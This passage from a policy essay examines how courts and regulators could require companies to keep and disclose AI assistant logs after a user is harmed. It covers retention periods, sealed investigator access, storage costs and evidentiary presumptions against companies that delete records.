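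In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule on lost electronic evidence. It applies when a party loses information it should have kept for an expected lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. To tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, the judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

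| Rule | What a company must keep or disclose | Would it help the pharmacy's customer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | Only if the assistant is high-risk and the duty has started |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence it has, on a court's order | Yes, if the record exists and the product is new enough |
| California SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Very unlikely |
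| California employment regulations | Employers' automated-decision data, for four years | No |
| Federal Rule 37(e) | Evidence for a lawsuit it should expect | Only if she complains before deletion |

The pharmacy chain could therefore routinely delete its logs every 30 days and usually face no penalty in federal court for losing evidence about a complaint that arrived on day 40. The European presumption doesn't depend on bad intent, but it doesn't cover logs that never existed.

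### Sealed access for investigators

One remedy is to let an independent investigator examine the full record under seal and publish only the findings. Courts already use parts of this arrangement, and METR's work on OpenAI's agent transcripts shows that a company can give outsiders raw reasoning and logs.

Companies object that system prompts contain trade secrets and chats contain private facts, but a finding such as "an outdated memory supplied the false statement" need not reveal the rest of the prompt or conversation. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold a company's own standing instructions, which contain nothing about the user. The investigator should choose what to examine, because a company has a motive to select records that favour it and may define relevance too narrowly. Pearl Cohen reports that in the New York copyright cases, Wang found that even conversations that didn't reproduce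 the plaintiffs' works could be relevant to OpenAI's defense.

People who cannot see a sealed record must trust the investigator. Corley's order offers a better default than sealing the whole record. Under it, dangerous instructions are narrowly redacted and the rest is disclosed unless someone shows a specific harm. A living user's medical or family details would often meet that test.

### Retention after an incident report

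A second remedy is to require a company to stop deleting the relevant records as soon as someone reports harm. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. A company with such a system could keep one account's records without keeping everyone's.

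Storing these records would cost little. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day, each with 28 kilobytes of text beyond the shared instructions. Keeping everything for two years would take about 20 terabytes. If users report one answer in 10,000, keeping the reported answers for two years would take about 2 gigabytes, and keeping all answers for a rolling 30 days would take about 840 gigabytes more. Recordings and images would make these totals much larger, but the proportions between them would be similar.

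The privacy objection is stronger, because this remedy requires storing everyone's chats for a short time. Otherwise, the evidence would be gone by the time someone reported a problem. This storage also conflicts with zero-retention agreements. A reasonable compromise would let the AI company keep nothing if the deployer keeps an encrypted copy for the same period. Users also need to be able to report an answer without knowing what caused it, since they can't name a memory or web page they never saw.

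Thirty days would still be too short for some harms. Soelberg's conversations went on for months, and his mother could not have reported chats she didn't know about. For health advice or products used by vulnerable people, a retention period closer to the AI Act's six months would be easier to defend, with strict limits on who can read the records.

### Presumptions against the party that controlled the log

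Without a penalty for missing records, a company may save money by keeping none. Suppose a customer's injury is worth $100,000 in damages, and a full record would show the pharmacy chain at fault in 40% of such cases. If the chain keeps the record, it pays $40,000 per case on average. If it keeps no record, and customers can prove their claims some other way in only 10% of cases, it pays an average of $10,000.

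Now suppose courts presume the chain was at fault when the record is missing, and the chain can clear itself with other evidence in 25% of cases. It then pays an average of $75,000 when the record is missing, so keeping the record becomes much cheaper than losing it.

The presumption doesn't make verdicts more accurate when the record is already gone. In this example, the old rule leaves 30 of every 100 customers without money they deserve, while the new one makes the chain pay in 35 cases where it was not at fault. The benefit comes from companies that start keeping records to avoid the presumption. If a company could not have kept the log, the presumption would only shift the mistakes from customers to the company.

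Companies also object that this would punish them for protecting privacy. The objection is sound when a user deletes a chat and later complains that it is missing, or when data protection law required the deletion, so the presumption should not apply in those cases. The objection is much weaker for a system prompt, a change history or a list of tool errors, which a company can usually keep without storing personal data.

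The presumption should also cover only what the missing record could have shown, and apply only against the party that controlled that record. If the AI company lost its own system message, the pharmacy chain should not have to prove what the message contained. If the chain kept the full context but lost a recording of the customer's voice, a court might presume that she gave the correct name of her medicine, but it would have no reason to presume that the memory software had failed.
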